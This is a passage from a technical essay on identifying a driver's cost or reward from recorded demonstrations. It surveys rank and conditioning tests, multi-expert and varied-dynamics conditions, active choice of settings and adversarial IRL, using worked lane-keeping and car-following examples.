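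*Online Inverse Optimal Control for Control-Constrained Discrete-Time Systems* (Molloy, Ford and Perez, 2020) extends the rank test to nonlinear dynamics and drives of unknown length. The unknowns are the weights and the first costate. These and the recorded motion determine all later costates, so each sample gives one linear equation per control if every control is strictly inside its limits.

Their simplest example is the lane model with a step of 1 and cost $x^2+\theta u^2$. The first two samples give

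$$2\theta u_0+\lambda_0-2x_0=0, \qquad 2\theta u_1+\lambda_0-2x_0-2x_1=0 .$$

One equation can't determine both $\theta$ and the costate $\lambda_0$, but subtracting the first equation from the second eliminates $\lambda_0$ and gives $\theta = x_1/(u_1-u_0)$. The recorded values give $6.42/(-2.30+3.58)\approx5.02$, and the true weight is 5.

In Molloy and colleagues' aircraft example, two control surfaces regulate the pitch, and at least one of them is at its limit from step 6 to step 33. The first six samples supply 12 equations for the seven numbers that are unknown once the scale is fixed, but the second surface's equations mostly repeat the first's because it has exactly half the effect on every state. The matrix stays singular or nearly singular until step 35, after which the method returns the true weights. Molloy and colleagues prove that the rank never falls as samples arrive, so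 an observer can keep recording until the test passes. However, samples recorded while a driver brakes as hard as the car allows add no equations.

Control engineers also use informativity conditions, which roughly require a finite set of samples to make the estimator's equations solvable. Jabbari Asl and Uchibe (2025), in *Data-Driven Inverse Optimal Control for Continuous-Time Nonlinear Systems*, point out that methods that estimate the cost and the value function together can fail such a condition, for example in linear systems with non-diagonal quadratic costs. This happens with the car, because $q_{12}$ and the coefficient of $x^2$ in the value function both multiply $2xv$ in the Bellman equation, so the matrix has two identical columns whatever the driver does.

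Jabbari Asl and Uchibe avoid the singular matrix by first fitting the control cost and the value function to the expert's actions, and then solving for the state cost. For the car, though, the first stage can't learn the coefficient of $x^2$, because it has no effect on the actions. The coefficient stays at its starting value, which comes from a randomly chosen initial cost, and the second stage uses it to compute $q_{12}$. This does no harm for their purpose, since they accept any cost that reproduces the expert's policy. But an observer who wants the driver's own weights gets a specific value of $q_{12}$ with no warning that the data didn't determine it.

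### Conditioning

Exact rank is a poor test for measured data. If the second-last position in the second drive above is wrong by 1 centimetre and everything else is exact, the matrix becomes full rank. The equations then have a unique solution with $q_{12}=0.75$ and $q_2=1.76$, although the true values are 0 and 1. Real data therefore require a test of how close the matrix is to losing rank.

Yu and Ni measure this at each stage of a harder problem, where the observer knows neither the dynamics nor the cost. Their method uses how the gain changes before the end of a finite horizon. In the lane model $\dot x = ax+bu$, the constant gain of 0.5 in the last section gave only the equation $a-0.5b=-0.5$. If the driver's cost includes nothing after the drive ends, the gain falls to 0.2 about 0.85 seconds before the end. At that moment the offset shrinks at a rate of 0.2, so $a-0.2b=-0.2$, and the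 two equations give $a=0$ and $b=1$.

They define three indices. Let the columns of $X(t)$ be the states of all the recorded drives at time $t$, let $K(t)$ be the gain and let $\bar K$ be its average over the horizon $T$. Write $\lambda_{\min}$ for the smallest eigenvalue. The first two are

$$c_X = \min_t \lambda_{\min}\big(X(t)X(t)^\top\big), \qquad c_{AB} = \lambda_{\min}\!\int_0^T \big(K(t)-\bar K\big)\big(K(t)-\bar K\big)^\top dt .$$

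The index $c_X$ is large when the drives differ in every direction of the state at every moment, which lets the observer compute the gain. The index $c_{AB}$ is large when the gain varies enough to separate $A$ from $B$. The third index, $c_{QRH}$, concerns the cost. An optimal driver satisfies $B^\top P(t)=RK(t)$ throughout the drive. The observer can change the cost by an amount of size 1, recompute $P$ with the driving held fixed, and measure how far the equation fails over the whole drive. The index $c_{QRH}$ is the smallest failure that any such change produces.

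The theorem assumes that the drives are noise-free and that their starting states span the state space. It also assumes that the linear dynamics are stabilisable, the controls have independent effects, the diagonal entries of $R$ have a fixed sum, and the final cost is $H=\alpha Q$ with $\alpha$ known. Under these assumptions, if $c_{AB}$ and $c_{QRH}$ are both positive, only one combination of $A$, $B$, $Q$, $R$ and $H$ fits the drives. When $Q$ is positive definite, a positive $c_{QRH}$ is also necessary for this uniqueness.

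The assumption about the final cost is essential. Yu and Ni show that other costs always fit if there are fewer controls than states, $Q$ is positive definite, and the final cost is free. These other costs come from the shaping terms described earlier, which in the car example pair a change in $q_{12}$ with a change in the final weight on $x^2$. The proportional form doesn't allow that pairing. But a motorway recording gives no reason to assume that the costs are proportional, or that $\alpha$ has any particular value. If the assumption is wrong, the method can still return a unique answer.

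For the lane driver with gain 0.5 and no final cost, $c_{AB}$ is 0.00004 for a 0.2-second drive, 0.145 for 10 seconds and 0.188 for 100 seconds. It never exceeds $\log 2-0.5\approx0.193$, because the gain is nearly constant except in the last few seconds.

Yu and Ni's algorithm smooths the recordings and computes the gain at each moment by least squares across the drives. It estimates how the controlled system moves from short changes in the state, then uses the variation in the gain to separate $A$ from $B$. Finally, it finds the cost function by solving a convex program. The error bound for each stage grows without limit as the corresponding index approaches zero. The method needs at least $n$ drives that share a clock and a known end, so it would suit repeated parking manoeuvres better than traffic.

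Their experiments were all simulated and used a more heavily regularised version of the algorithm. For two masses on springs, with noise at about 3% of the signal, increasing the number of drives from 30 to 1,000 reduced the median cost error from 6.4% to 1.6%. However, the fit also fixed the sum of the diagonal entries of $Q$ at its true value. Because the scale of $R$ was fixed too, the data did not have to determine the overall balance between state errors and effort, which an observer of real driving would most want to know.

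With six masses and 10% noise, the cost error was 5.4%, compared with 15.5% for a method that identifies the dynamics first and then the cost. When Yu and Ni gave that method the same cost constraints and weighting, its error fell to 10.0%, so slightly more than half the original difference came from the cost stage.

They then deliberately weakened the data for a different system with four states and two controls. The table gives average errors over 30 trials. The last column compares drives under the recovered controller with the expert's.

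| Data | Dynamics error | Cost error | Mismatch in driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 drives of 2 seconds | 0.063 | 0.047 | 0.0007 |
| 8 drives of 0.2 seconds, starting five times closer to the target | 1.936 | 0.677 | 0.102 |
| 12 drives of 2 seconds, cost fitted to the first 0.1 seconds | 0.066 | 0.658 | 0.525 |

In the last row, the state and dynamics indices stayed close to their values for the good data. Only the cost index was low, at 0.056, which correctly locates the problem in the cost stage. But the short drives had a cost index of 0.006 with almost the same cost error, so an observer can't use one threshold for all datasets. The indices also depend on units, since recording every state in centimetres instead of metres would multiply $c_X$ by 10,000.

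### What weak directions look like in fitted weights

Nobody has derived such indices for the costs that most driving studies fit, but the observer can still compute singular values numerically. Each singular value $\sigma$ corresponds to one direction in parameter space, and moving the parameters a distance $\delta$ in that direction changes the predicted actions by about $\sigma\delta$. Errors of size $\epsilon$ in the recorded actions therefore shift the estimate by about $\epsilon/\sigma$ in that direction.

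If the driver with gain $(1,2)$ starts one metre ahead of the target with $v=-0.9$ instead of $-1$, the drive no longer stays on the line $v=-x$, so in principle it determines both gains. But the smaller singular value is 83 times smaller than for a car that starts at rest. With ten samples a second and accelerometer errors of only 0.005 m/s², the estimate along the weak direction has a standard deviation of 0.63.

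An observer who splits the data in half, with one such drive in each half, could easily get gains of $(0.58, 1.53)$ from one half and $(1.43, 2.47)$ from the other. The first pair gives a position weight of 0.33 and a speed weight of 1.2, and the second gives 2.0 and 3.2. The difference between the speed and position weights changes much less, from 0.86 to 1.22. So the observer can report the difference with some confidence, but not the individual weights.

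Refitting from random starting weights detects a singular value that is exactly zero, which splitting the data can miss. Each start then returns different weights, as with the random $q_{12}$ in the last section, but two halves of the data fitted from the same start can agree perfectly because both keep the undetermined value from that start. If the singular value is small but not zero and the problem is convex, a search run to convergence returns the same weights from every start, while the two halves of the data give different weights. In practice a search often stops early, when the fit is hardly improving, so different starts give different weights too. An observer should run both tests, and split the data by whole drives rather than by samples, since neighbouring samples share most of their motion and their errors.

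A penalty on large weights can hide both symptoms. Repeating the fit with a tenth of the penalty shows which weights depend on it. For maximum-entropy fits, the likelihood is almost flat in any direction where the covariance matrix of the features under the model, taken without the penalty term, has a near-zero eigenvalue.

Singular values depend on units, so it helps to translate them into changes in behaviour. The observer can double one weight, refit the others, and compare the change in predicted actions with the noise. If the change is well below the noise even after averaging over all the recorded drives, the data do not determine that weight to within a factor of two.

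### Steady cruising

Data from a car that holds its lane, speed and gap perfectly fail every test in this section. Their affine hull is a single point. In Molloy and colleagues' example, the formula $\theta = x_1/(u_1-u_0)$ becomes $0/0$, and they list trajectories that stay at an equilibrium among the cases where their rank condition fails. The data show where the driver settles, such as the preferred gap, but any positive weights would keep a car at its target once it is there.

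Real cruising contains small deviations, which carry some information. The entropy-regularised lane driver from the first section had an average gain of 0.488 and random sideways speeds with a standard deviation of 0.11 metres per second, redrawn ten times a second. With this noise, the car stays within about 3.5 centimetres of the centre most of the time. The precision of a least-squares estimate of the gain depends on the sum of the squared offsets in the recording. A single recovery from one metre off centre adds about 10.5 square metres to that sum, while cruising adds 0.00125 per sample. It therefore takes 8,400 samples, or 14 minutes of cruising, to provide as much information as one recovery, which is mostly over in five seconds.

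That comparison assumes perfect measurement. If each recorded position has an independent error of 1 centimetre, the bias formula from the section on time steps gives a gain of 1.19 instead of 0.488, which makes the inferred $q/\rho$ more than six times too large. Recording more cruising makes this wrong estimate more precise without reducing the bias, and both halves of the data will give about the same wrong value.

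## Collecting demonstrations that remove the ambiguity

More varied driving can fix a weak dataset, but it cannot distinguish between rewards that produce the same policy. To distinguish between them, the observer needs to see the same driver, or another driver with the same reward, in a setting where those rewards lead to different behaviour. Observing one policy narrows the possible rewards to a family, with one member for every possible value function. Observing another under different dynamics or a different discount factor gives a second family. The true reward belongs to both families, so it is identified if they have only one member in common.

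Cao and colleagues make this precise for finitely many states and actions. Let $\pi$, $v$ and $\gamma$ be the policy, value function and discount factor in the first setting, and mark those of the second with a tilde. Writing the shared reward in both ways and subtracting gives

$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi(u|x)}{\tilde\pi(u|x)} = \tilde v(x) - \tilde\gamma\,\tilde{\mathbb{E}}[\tilde v(x')] - v(x) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(x')] .$$

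The observer knows the left-hand side, and the unknown value functions enter the right-hand side linearly. The reward can be identified at best up to an added constant. Cao and colleagues call the two settings value-distinguishing if this constant is the only ambiguity, i.e. if any shaping term that potentials can produce in both settings comes only from constant potentials. They prove that in this case either no reward explains both policies, or the policies determine the reward up to an added constant.

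They tested this on the system with 10 states and 5 actions, where one policy with a discount factor of 0.95 had left 10 numbers undetermined. When they added a second policy for the same reward with a discount factor of 0.25, all six initial guesses led to the true reward up to a constant, with small numerical errors. The two policies give 50 equations for the 20 unknown values, and the extra equations can be used to check that the reward is the same for both. But the two discount factors are extremely different. At one decision per second, the second expert gives a reward three seconds away less than 2% of its full weight, and few drivers discount the future that heavily.

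### Halving the steering

In a linear-quadratic problem the families are lines, and we can find where they cross by hand. Let the next state be $ax+bu$ plus noise of constant size. Apart from sign, the potential $x^2$ contributes

$$(\gamma a^2-1)\,x^2 + 2\gamma ab\,xu + \gamma b^2u^2$$

to the reward, and the potential $x$ contributes $(\gamma a-1)\,x + \gamma b\,u$. Two settings determine a quadratic reward up to a constant exactly when neither expression in the first setting is a multiple of its counterpart in the second. This is the linear-quadratic theorem of Cao and colleagues, with one correction. Their paper prints $\gamma a+1$ in the linear term, where the derivation gives $\gamma a-1$.

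The sign can change the conclusion. With the correct sign and $\gamma=0.9$, the settings $a=b=1$ and $a=0.9$, $b=1.9$ give the linear expressions $-0.1x+0.9u$ and $-0.19x+1.71u$. The second is 1.9 times the first, so the linear part of the reward stays ambiguous. The printed formula gives $1.9x+0.9u$ and $1.81x+1.71u$, which are not proportional, so one would wrongly conclude that the two settings are enough to remove the ambiguity.

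Changing only the discount factor always removes the ambiguity here if the control affects the state, because $\gamma$ multiplies everything in each expression except the $-1$.

Return to the driver whose next lane offset is $x+u$, with discount factor 0.9 and temperature 1. On the original car, the driver's policy leaves the family

$$-(u+0.5x)^2 + p\,(-0.1x^2+1.8xu+0.9u^2),$$

which contains both $r_{\text{habit}}$ (at $p=0$) and $r_{\text{centre}}$. Now halve the steering, so that the next offset is $x+0.5u$, and suppose the driver's gain rises to 0.561 and the variance to 0.719. The second family is

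$$-0.695\,(u+0.561x)^2 + s\,(-0.1x^2+0.9xu+0.225u^2).$$

The free directions $(-0.1,\,1.8,\,0.9)$ and $(-0.1,\,0.9,\,0.225)$ are not parallel, so the lines can cross only once. Matching the coefficients of $x^2$ and $xu$ gives

$$s-p = 0.311, \qquad 1.8p-0.9s = 0.220,$$

so $p\approx0.556$ and $s\approx0.867$. Putting either value back gives $-0.306x^2-0.5u^2$, which is $r_{\text{centre}}$. The linear directions $(-0.1,\,0.9)$ and $(-0.1,\,0.45)$ are not parallel either, so only a constant remains unknown.

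We have not yet used the coefficient of $u^2$, which is $-0.5$ in both families. This agreement tests the assumptions. If the gain had risen to 0.56 while the variance stayed at 0.50, the first two equations would still have had a solution, but the third would not have held. The observer would then know that no single quadratic reward at this temperature explains both recordings.

If the driver keeps steering exactly as before, the families meet at $p=s=0$ and the observer concludes that the reward is $r_{\text{habit}}$. A driver who wants to stay in the lane centre but has not noticed the change in the steering would behave the same way. The method assumes that the driver knows the new dynamics, so the observer should exclude data from the first minutes in an unfamiliar car.

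### What a different car cannot reveal

For motion along the road, the obvious experiment is to load the car or fit stronger brakes. Let $x$ be the position error, $v$ the speed error and $\dot v = bu$, where $b$ is smaller for a heavier car. The cost per second is $q_1x^2+2q_{12}xv+q_2v^2+\rho u^2$, and we cannot determine $q_{12}$ from one car's average response.

Take $q_1=1$, $q_2=2$ and $\rho=1$. With $b=1$, the driver's gains on position and speed are 1 and 2. If the car becomes twice as heavy, so that $b=0.5$, the Riccati equation gives gains of 1 and

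$$\sqrt{\frac{q_2}{\rho}+\frac{2}{b}\sqrt{\frac{q_1}{\rho}}} = \sqrt6 \approx 2.45 .$$

The driving has changed, but $q_{12}$ appears in neither gain. Every value from $-\sqrt2$ to $\sqrt2$ predicts the same response in both cars.

No other car would help. With discount rate $\beta$,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(e^{-\beta t}x^2\big) = e^{-\beta t}\,(2xv-\beta x^2),$$

and the only fact about the car in this equation is that $v$ is the rate of change of $x$. That stays true with worn brakes, a trailer or a steep hill. Adding a multiple of $2xv-\beta x^2$ to the cost therefore changes the total by the same amount for every drive from a given start, as long as the discounted squared error dies away. The families for different cars all contain this direction, so they can't meet in one point. (Allowing products of state and action adds two more free directions. With discounting, a second value of $b$ removes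 both of those and still leaves this one.)

Sampling doesn't change the argument. With exact sampling and no discounting, the free term was $2h\,xv$ per step for any acceleration, and therefore for any car.

The same calculation shows that two costs differing by this term predict the same driving in every car at that discount rate, so the ambiguity is harmless for many purposes. This is consistent with the 2023 result of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour that predictions agree under all small changes of dynamics only when the reward is known up to a constant. Their theorem covers every possible transition law, including ones in which position doesn't follow speed, and no change to a car produces those.

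Demonstrations at a second discount rate separate the two terms, because the observer can recover the sum $q_1+\beta q_{12}$ at each rate $\beta$. If $q_1=q_{12}=1$, the sum is 1.1 at $\beta=0.1$ and 1.5 at $\beta=0.5$, so $q_{12}=(1.5-1.1)/(0.5-0.1)=1$. With demonstrations only at $\beta=0.1$, a cost with $q_1=1.1$ and no cross term fits equally well, but it predicts a sum of 1.1 instead of 1.5 for the less patient driver with $\beta=0.5$.

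### Unknown discount rates and known endings

Using this difference requires knowing both discount factors. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, study experts who share a reward but have different, unknown discount factors. For entropy-regularised experts, they show that if the assumed discount factors are wrong, there may be no reward that fits, or exactly one up to a constant, which may be false. So finding a unique reward doesn't show that the assumed discount factors were right. In their experiments with more than two experts, only a small set of discount factors allowed any reward to fit, and they conclude that the data often identify the discount factors too.

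That conclusion doesn't carry over to the lane model, where $q/\rho = K^2+\beta K$, because each new driver adds one equation and one unknown rate. Suppose the true $q/\rho$ is 1.1 and two drivers with rates 0.1 and 0.5 have gains of 1 and 0.83. Rates of 0.5 and 0.98 fit these gains equally well but give a ratio of 1.5. A hundred more drivers with unknown rates would not determine which ratio is right. Yao and colleagues' experts act in systems with many states, so each policy provides many numbers but adds only one unknown discount factor.

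A drive with a known ending provides several settings at once, because a driver with one decision left faces a different problem from a driver with ten left, even under the same reward. Cao and colleagues give a condition under which the policy over the whole drive determines the reward up to a constant, assuming that the reward doesn't change over time and that the observer knows the reward for the final state. Each possible sequence of actions gives a vector of the expected number of visits to each state, with later visits discounted. The condition is that every state is reachable at the last decision and that there are as many linearly independent vectors as states.

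Their example has three places. From A the agent can go to B or C, from C only to B, and from B only to A. Paths of seven time points can visit A, B and C $(3,2,2)$, $(3,3,1)$ or $(4,3,0)$ times. These three lists are linearly independent, so without discounting a horizon of seven is long enough. For a car, a known ending also reveals the cross term, which no change of vehicle can do. A demonstration of parking is therefore more useful than one of driving with a loaded boot.

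### Conditions for several experts

The definition of value-distinguishing settings is awkward to check, since it quantifies over all potentials. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a rank test. Let $T_u$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action $u$ in the first setting and $\tilde T_u$ the one in the second. For each action, write the block

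$$\big[\;I-\gamma T_u \quad I-\tilde\gamma\tilde T_u\;\big]$$

and stack the blocks. With $n$ states the result has $2n$ columns, and two entropy-regularised experts determine the reward up to a constant if and only if its rank is $2n-1$. For three experts, a larger matrix must have rank $3n-1$. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always 35, as required.

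If only the discount factor changes, the test is simpler: we subtract the transition matrix of each action from that of one chosen action, stack the differences, and check that the result has rank $n-1$. The earlier grid, where every action moves the car exactly one cell left or right, fails this test. Consider a potential that is 1 on even cells and $-1$ on odd cells. From any given cell, its expected next value is the same whichever way the car moves, so its shaping term is a multiple of the same alternating pattern at every discount factor.

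The observer usually has to estimate the transition matrices, and small errors can turn a deficient matrix into one of full rank. Rolland and colleagues prove that the true matrix passes the test if the estimated matrix's second-smallest singular value is above a threshold. With five actions and discount factors of at most 0.9, the threshold is 2.85 times the error in the transition matrices.

No number of experts can identify the reward if the state includes an exogenous variable, one that evolves the same way whatever the expert does. For example, a driver may hate rain but can't stop it, so a fixed penalty for every rainy minute changes no decision. The position-speed term is similar. The driver controls speed but can't change how speed changes position.

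For such cases, Rolland and colleagues seek a reward that gives the optimal policy in a new environment, even if the full reward can't be identified. They prove that every reward compatible with two observed experts does this in a third environment exactly when an expert there would reveal nothing more about the reward. They tested this on a windy grid with 400 states, where the wind direction is part of the state and changes at random. The reward remained unidentifiable, as expected from the theory. After four experts with different wind distributions, further experts added no information, and the recovered reward produced the right policy under a wind distribution none of them had faced. Rolland and colleagues conjecture that four experts were enough because the wind had four possible directions.

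### How different the settings must be

If the policies are known perfectly, any two settings that pass the rank test are enough, however similar they are, but with real data a small difference between the settings is nearly useless. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, where both experts receive a reward of 1 in one state and 0 in the other. The first expert's actions have no effect on the next state, and the second expert's actions have a very slight effect in only one state. The two settings pass the rank test, yet the reward with its sign reversed explains the first expert perfectly and the second almost perfectly.

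Suppose the agent is now in an environment where it can choose to stay in the good state. At a discount factor of 0.9 and temperature 1, the smooth Bellman equation gives a 34% chance of leaving that state at each step under the true reward and a 64% chance under the reversed one. The observer has therefore learned the opposite of what the experts want, despite passing the test for identifying the reward.

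Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with the angles between the two sets of free directions. The smallest angle is always zero, because both sets contain the constants. The second-smallest, $\theta_2$, measures how clearly the settings separate everything else. If both experts are within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal for the recovered reward, then in any new environment the policy it produces falls short of the best by at most

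$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)},$$

where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are constants of the problem. At small angles, halving the angle makes this bound four times as large.

The lane example shows roughly how large these effects can be, although the theorem covers only finite systems and angles between quadratic rewards depend on the units. The free directions for full and halved steering are about 13 degrees apart. If steering is only 10% weaker, its free direction is $(-0.1,\,1.62,\,0.729)$, which is 2.4 degrees from the direction for full steering. An error that displaces one line by a given distance then moves the crossing point more than five times as far as it would with halved steering, and the factor $1/\sin^2(\theta_2/2)$ is about 30 times larger.

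They also prove that a reward learned from one expert transfers approximately to dynamics close enough to the expert's, with closeness measured by the largest angle. So an observer who only wants predictions for a slightly heavier car may not need a second expert.

The constants in these bounds are enormous. With entropy regularisation, the two-expert bound contains the number of actions raised to the power $2+1/(1-\gamma)$. For two actions and a discount factor of 0.99, that factor alone is about $5\times10^{30}$. I would therefore use the theorem to compare possible settings, not to decide how many drives to record. The comparison held up in a simulated grid with one expert in a north wind and another in an east wind. Stronger winds gave larger angles, and the recovered rewards transferred better to a south wind and to a windless grid with relabelled actions.

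### Choosing the settings

If the experimenter can choose the environments in which the expert acts, a few well-chosen ones may reveal as much about the reward as many others would. Amin and Singh (2016) analyse this in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for an expert who always acts optimally and whose reward depends only on the state. They first assume that the experimenter can impose any dynamics.

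The experimenter first pairs the states and lets the expert either stay or switch within each pair. Staying shows that the current state is worth at least as much as its partner. Each experiment halves the candidates for the best state, and a second series of pairings finds the worst. Next, the expert in every other state chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best with probability $1-\alpha$. A binary search over $\alpha$ locates each state's reward on a scale from worst to best, and each experiment tests all these states at once. With 100 states and a precision of 0.01, the whole procedure takes about 21 experiments.

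Such gambles aren't possible on a real road, so Amin and Singh also consider choosing from a fixed list of environments. Their algorithm picks the environment that rules out the most remaining reward functions in the worst case, and they prove that it needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible plan. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always heads for a square $x$. Moving the walls shows that another square, $y$, also has a reward, because the agent prefers $y$ when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ is at most 4. In simulated 10-by-10 mazes with rewards between 0 and 10, even the best single-maze method they tried misestimated the reward of at least one square by more than 5.

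The method of Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chooses settings for an entropy-regularised expert and works from recorded drives instead of known policies. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the observer knows the temperature. For each available setting $P$, a matrix $H_P$ measures how strongly the expert's policy there responds to a change in each direction of the weights. Adding up these matrices over the demonstrations collected so far gives $H_k$. The information still to gain from $P$ is

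$$g_k(P) = \big\|H_k^{-1/2}H_P\,H_k^{-1/2}\big\| ,$$

the largest eigenvalue of the matrix inside, with a generalised inverse if some direction has no information at all.

Suppose the demonstrations have already supplied 100 units of information about one weight and 1 unit about another. A setting that adds 5 units about the first weight has a gain of 0.05, while one that adds half a unit about the second has a gain of 0.5, so the observer should choose the second setting.

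The matrices depend on the unknown reward, so the algorithm begins with a warm-up that goes through all the settings in turn. It then estimates the gains from the current weights, requests a demonstration where the gain is largest, refits and repeats. Villin and colleagues prove that after the warm-up, the worst loss over the available settings shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of settings. For a setting outside the list, the bound has an extra term that more demonstrations can't reduce, which accounts for directions that matter in that setting but that no listed setting reveals.

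In the first experiments, the observer could choose among 10 random environments with 20 states and 5 actions each. The table shows the worst loss, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations. In the first column, the 10 available environments all differed from each other about equally. In the second, some were near-duplicates and others were unlike the rest.

| How the observer chose settings | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
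|---|---|---|
| By information gain, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| By information gain, after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One setting throughout | 18.18 | 24.36 |

In the evenly different set, taking the settings in turn did nearly as well as choosing among them, so most of the benefit came from having several settings. Choosing mattered when some settings were redundant. With 100 random mazes, selection without a warm-up reached the same loss with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. Selection with a warm-up, which is the version the proof covers, did worse than selection without one, so the theory is more conservative than necessary.

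The algorithm often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. An entropy-regularised expert then wanders uniformly, which shows that all the reachable squares are worth the same. This inference depends entirely on the model of the expert. A person in a maze with no way out might search systematically or stop, and the observer would interpret that as a preference among squares. The experts in these tests were all simulated and followed the model exactly.

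### Load, grip, speed limits and time pressure

Villin and colleagues point out that a robotics laboratory can easily vary mass and friction, and a driving simulator can vary road conditions, while each demonstration takes a skilled person's time. Amin and Singh suggest asking a vehicle's operator to drive over several terrains. But drivers may accept risks in a simulator that they would avoid on a road, because a simulated crash hurts nobody, and in that case the simulator and road recordings do not share a reward.

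Load is the easiest thing to vary on a real road, and varying it is a good way to tell whether a driver minds pressing the pedals or the resulting acceleration. In the acceleration model, a driver who minds pressing the pedals responds to a position error with an acceleration proportional to $b$. Adding 300 kilograms to a 1,500-kilogram car lowers $b$, and therefore this response, by 17%. A driver who minds only acceleration presses harder and drives exactly as before. Detecting a 17% difference requires gains accurate to a few percent, which few of the recordings in the last section would provide. A lorry that weighs 15 tonnes empty and 40 loaded would be far better, because loading it lowers $b$ by 62% and the same person often drives it both empty and loaded.

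Road grip has almost no effect on gentle driving, because a car on a wet road still responds normally to the pedals until the tyres slip. In an emergency, though, halving the grip doubles the shortest stopping distance, from about 57 to 115 metres at 30 metres per second if the dry road has a friction coefficient of 0.8. A driver who leaves a longer gap in the rain therefore reveals something about how strongly they want to avoid a collision, and ordinary recordings contain little information about this. But the gap also depends on how slippery the driver believes the road to be, so a short gap could mean that the driver underestimates the danger or doesn't mind it.

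Observing a driver under different speed limits can reveal the speed they prefer. If a driver does exactly 100 km/h under a limit of 100, the observer learns only that the desired speed is at least 100. If the same driver does 112 when the limit rises to 120, then 112 is the desired speed, at least on an open road. Motorways with variable limits provide such pairs of observations without any experiment, but the limit often falls because traffic is heavy, in which case the limit and the traffic change together.

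Time pressure usually changes the reward rather than the discount rate, so it usually can't supply the change in discount rate that would reveal $q_{12}$. A driver who is late for a train gives each minute more weight, and every theorem above requires the reward to stay the same. Treating lateness as impatience would wrongly attribute the change to the discount rate. A deadline is more useful as a known end time, provided the observer also knows the penalty for arriving late.

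Rolland and colleagues note that a single expert in an environment that changes over time can replace several experts, if the reward is fixed and the expert adapts to each change. This seems the best source of data for driving, since two people who drive differently may want different things. A year of one person's driving includes rain, passengers, roadworks and hired cars. The observer has to record which of these applied to each drive, because the equations require both the driving data and the dynamics of each setting.

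## Restricting the reward, or choosing among those that fit

Often the observer has recordings of one driver in one car and no way to get more. The recordings leave a family of rewards, and only an assumption can narrow it down. The lane driver whose next offset is $x+u$ shows what each assumption does. At a discount factor of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, this driver's steering left the family

$$r_p = -(u+0.5x)^2 + p\,(-0.1x^2+1.8xu+0.9u^2),$$

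with $p$ below about 0.86 and $-px^2$ as the value of being at offset $x$. It contains $r_{\text{habit}}$ (at $p=0$) and $r_{\text{centre}}$ (at $p=0.556$). Most of the assumptions below pick a value of $p$, and the recording can't show whether the choice was right.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Suppose the driver cares where the car is and not what the driver does to get it there. Adversarial IRL, which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2018, relies on this assumption. It trains a policy $\pi$ to drive like the expert and a classifier to tell the two apart. The classifier looks at one step, from $x$ to $x'$ under action $u$, and estimates the probability that the expert took it:

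$$D = \frac{e^{f}}{e^{f}+\pi(u|x)}, \qquad f = g(x)+\gamma h(x')-h(x).$$

The functions $g$ and $h$ are neural networks. The observer hopes that $g$ will become the reward and $h$ the value function. Training alternates between improving the classifier and changing the policy so that its steps look more like the expert's.

If the policy matches the expert's, the classifier can do no better than chance, so $D=\tfrac12$ and $f=\log\pi(u|x)$. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, points out that this adds no information, since the observer could have read the log-probabilities from the expert's policy. Only the restriction that $g$ cannot depend on the action helps identify the reward. Without it, any $h$ would fit, because $g$ could be adjusted to compensate.

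The restriction can help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes an experiment by Fu and colleagues in which a simulated four-legged ant loses the use of two legs after training. A method that only imitates the expert failed completely, while the reward from adversarial IRL let the ant learn to crawl.

Kang proves that $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant under four conditions: the true reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic, the states are suitably connected, and training reaches the exact equilibrium. Gusts violate the second condition by making the dynamics random. The value of $h(x')$ then varies with the gust while $\log\pi(u|x)$ does not, so in general no choice of $g$ and $h$ makes the two sides of the equation equal at every step. Replacing $h(x')$ with its expected value removes this mismatch,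 but the solution is unique only if the actions affect the next state in enough different ways.

Cao and colleagues found that Fu and colleagues had not stated precisely the role of actions in connecting states, and that on some readings their conditions are insufficient. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such pairs joins them. They prove that for deterministic dynamics, a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when all states are linked. The same holds for random dynamics if, in every state, the actions have as many linearly independent effects as there are possible next states. Without that condition, linking isn't enough. For example, if the only action can lead to any state, all states are linked, but the agent makes no choices from which to infer the reward.

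The car with acceleration control fails the test. With exact sampling, every acceleration from position error $x$ and speed error $v$ leads to a state with the same value of $x'-\tfrac12hv'$, namely $x+\tfrac12hv$. Two states with different values of this quantity therefore never have a common predecessor, and no chain can join them. For any function $\psi$, the observer can add

$$\psi(x-\tfrac12hv)-\gamma\,\psi(x+\tfrac12hv)$$

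to the reward without changing the driving. With $\psi(y)=y^2$ and no discounting, this is $-2h\,xv$, the cross term of the earlier sections. The cross term depends only on the state, so assuming a state-only reward does nothing to remove it.

The lane model passes the test, because the driver can steer from any offset to any other, but a state-only reward may not exist. In $r_p$, the $xu$ term vanishes at $p=0.556$ and the $u^2$ term at $p=1.11$, so no $p$ removes both. To see which drivers have such a reward, suppose it is $-\alpha x^2$. The value of an offset is then also $-\alpha x^2$ plus a constant, and the driver picks $u$ with probability proportional to $e^{-0.9\alpha(x+u)^2}$. The average action is $-x$ whatever $\alpha$ is, because the reward doesn't penalize steering and the driver therefore has no reason to put off any of the correction.

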